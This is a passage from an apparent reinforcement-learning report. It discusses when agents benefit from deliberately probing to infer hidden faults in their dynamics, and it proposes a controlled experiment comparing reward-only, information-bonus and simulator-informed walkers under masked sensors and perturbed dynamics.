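Deliberate probing is most justified when normal actions don't reveal the cause and the possible causes need different responses. In the earlier example, no amount of memory could have helped the agent tell the normal boat from the reversed one, because both moved identically under the usual rule. Training on every combination also becomes harder as the number of possible faults grows, and a real fault may be one that nobody simulated. An agent that keeps learning a model could still probe such a fault if its sensors register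 the effect and it has enough time.

Trial and error may fail to find a good probe even when one exists. A probe lowers reward immediately and raises it later only if the agent already knows how to use the result. Early in training the agent doesn't know how, so it may learn to avoid probing. A temporary bonus for gaining information could keep it probing until it learns to use the results. Removing the bonus later would show whether probing gains more reward than it loses.

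### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these arguments by training three walkers with the same memory network, the same amount of practice and the same random combinations of masked sensors and changed dynamics. One would learn from the task reward alone. Another would also receive a bonus for gaining information about its state and dynamics. The third would still have masked sensors, but would receive the length of any delay and the weight of its torso from the simulator. Researchers would then test all three under normal conditions, with each perturbation alone and with both together, using perturbation strengths that were not in training.

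| Result under both perturbations | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The informed walker falls | Not knowing the dynamics is not the main problem |
| The informed and reward-only walkers both stay up | Memory and joint training are enough |
| Only the reward-only walker falls | The information bonus provides what was missing |
| Only the informed walker stays up | The information is valuable, but the bonus does not obtain it in time |

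A walker trained only under standard conditions should take the same tests, to show how much of any improvement comes from joint training.

If the walker with the bonus did best, researchers would still have to check that the information from probing was the reason, because probing may also slow the walker down, and slower walking could be safer by itself. To test this, another walker could make the same probing movements while its memory received no readings from them. The perturbations should also last until the end of the episode, because the Hold test on robot arms suggested that pausing can help simply by letting a disturbance pass.

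Banerjee and Goan want benchmarks to reward caution, so that an agent that gives up 5% of its speed to check a safety constraint can outscore a reckless one that succeeds by luck. Averaging over enough episodes already reduces the effect of luck, since a reckless agent will fall in some of them. This comparison should use the ordinary return, including any reward lost to probes and falls, because a bonus for caution could make probing look successful even if it prevented no falls.

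The test would need 32 training seeds per walker to compare two walkers' excess losses with a standard error of 5% of normal performance. The comparison involves eight average returns, and this estimate assumes that each return varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 10% of normal performance. Starting some perturbations while the walker is standing still and others in mid-stride would show whether probing helps only when there is time for it.
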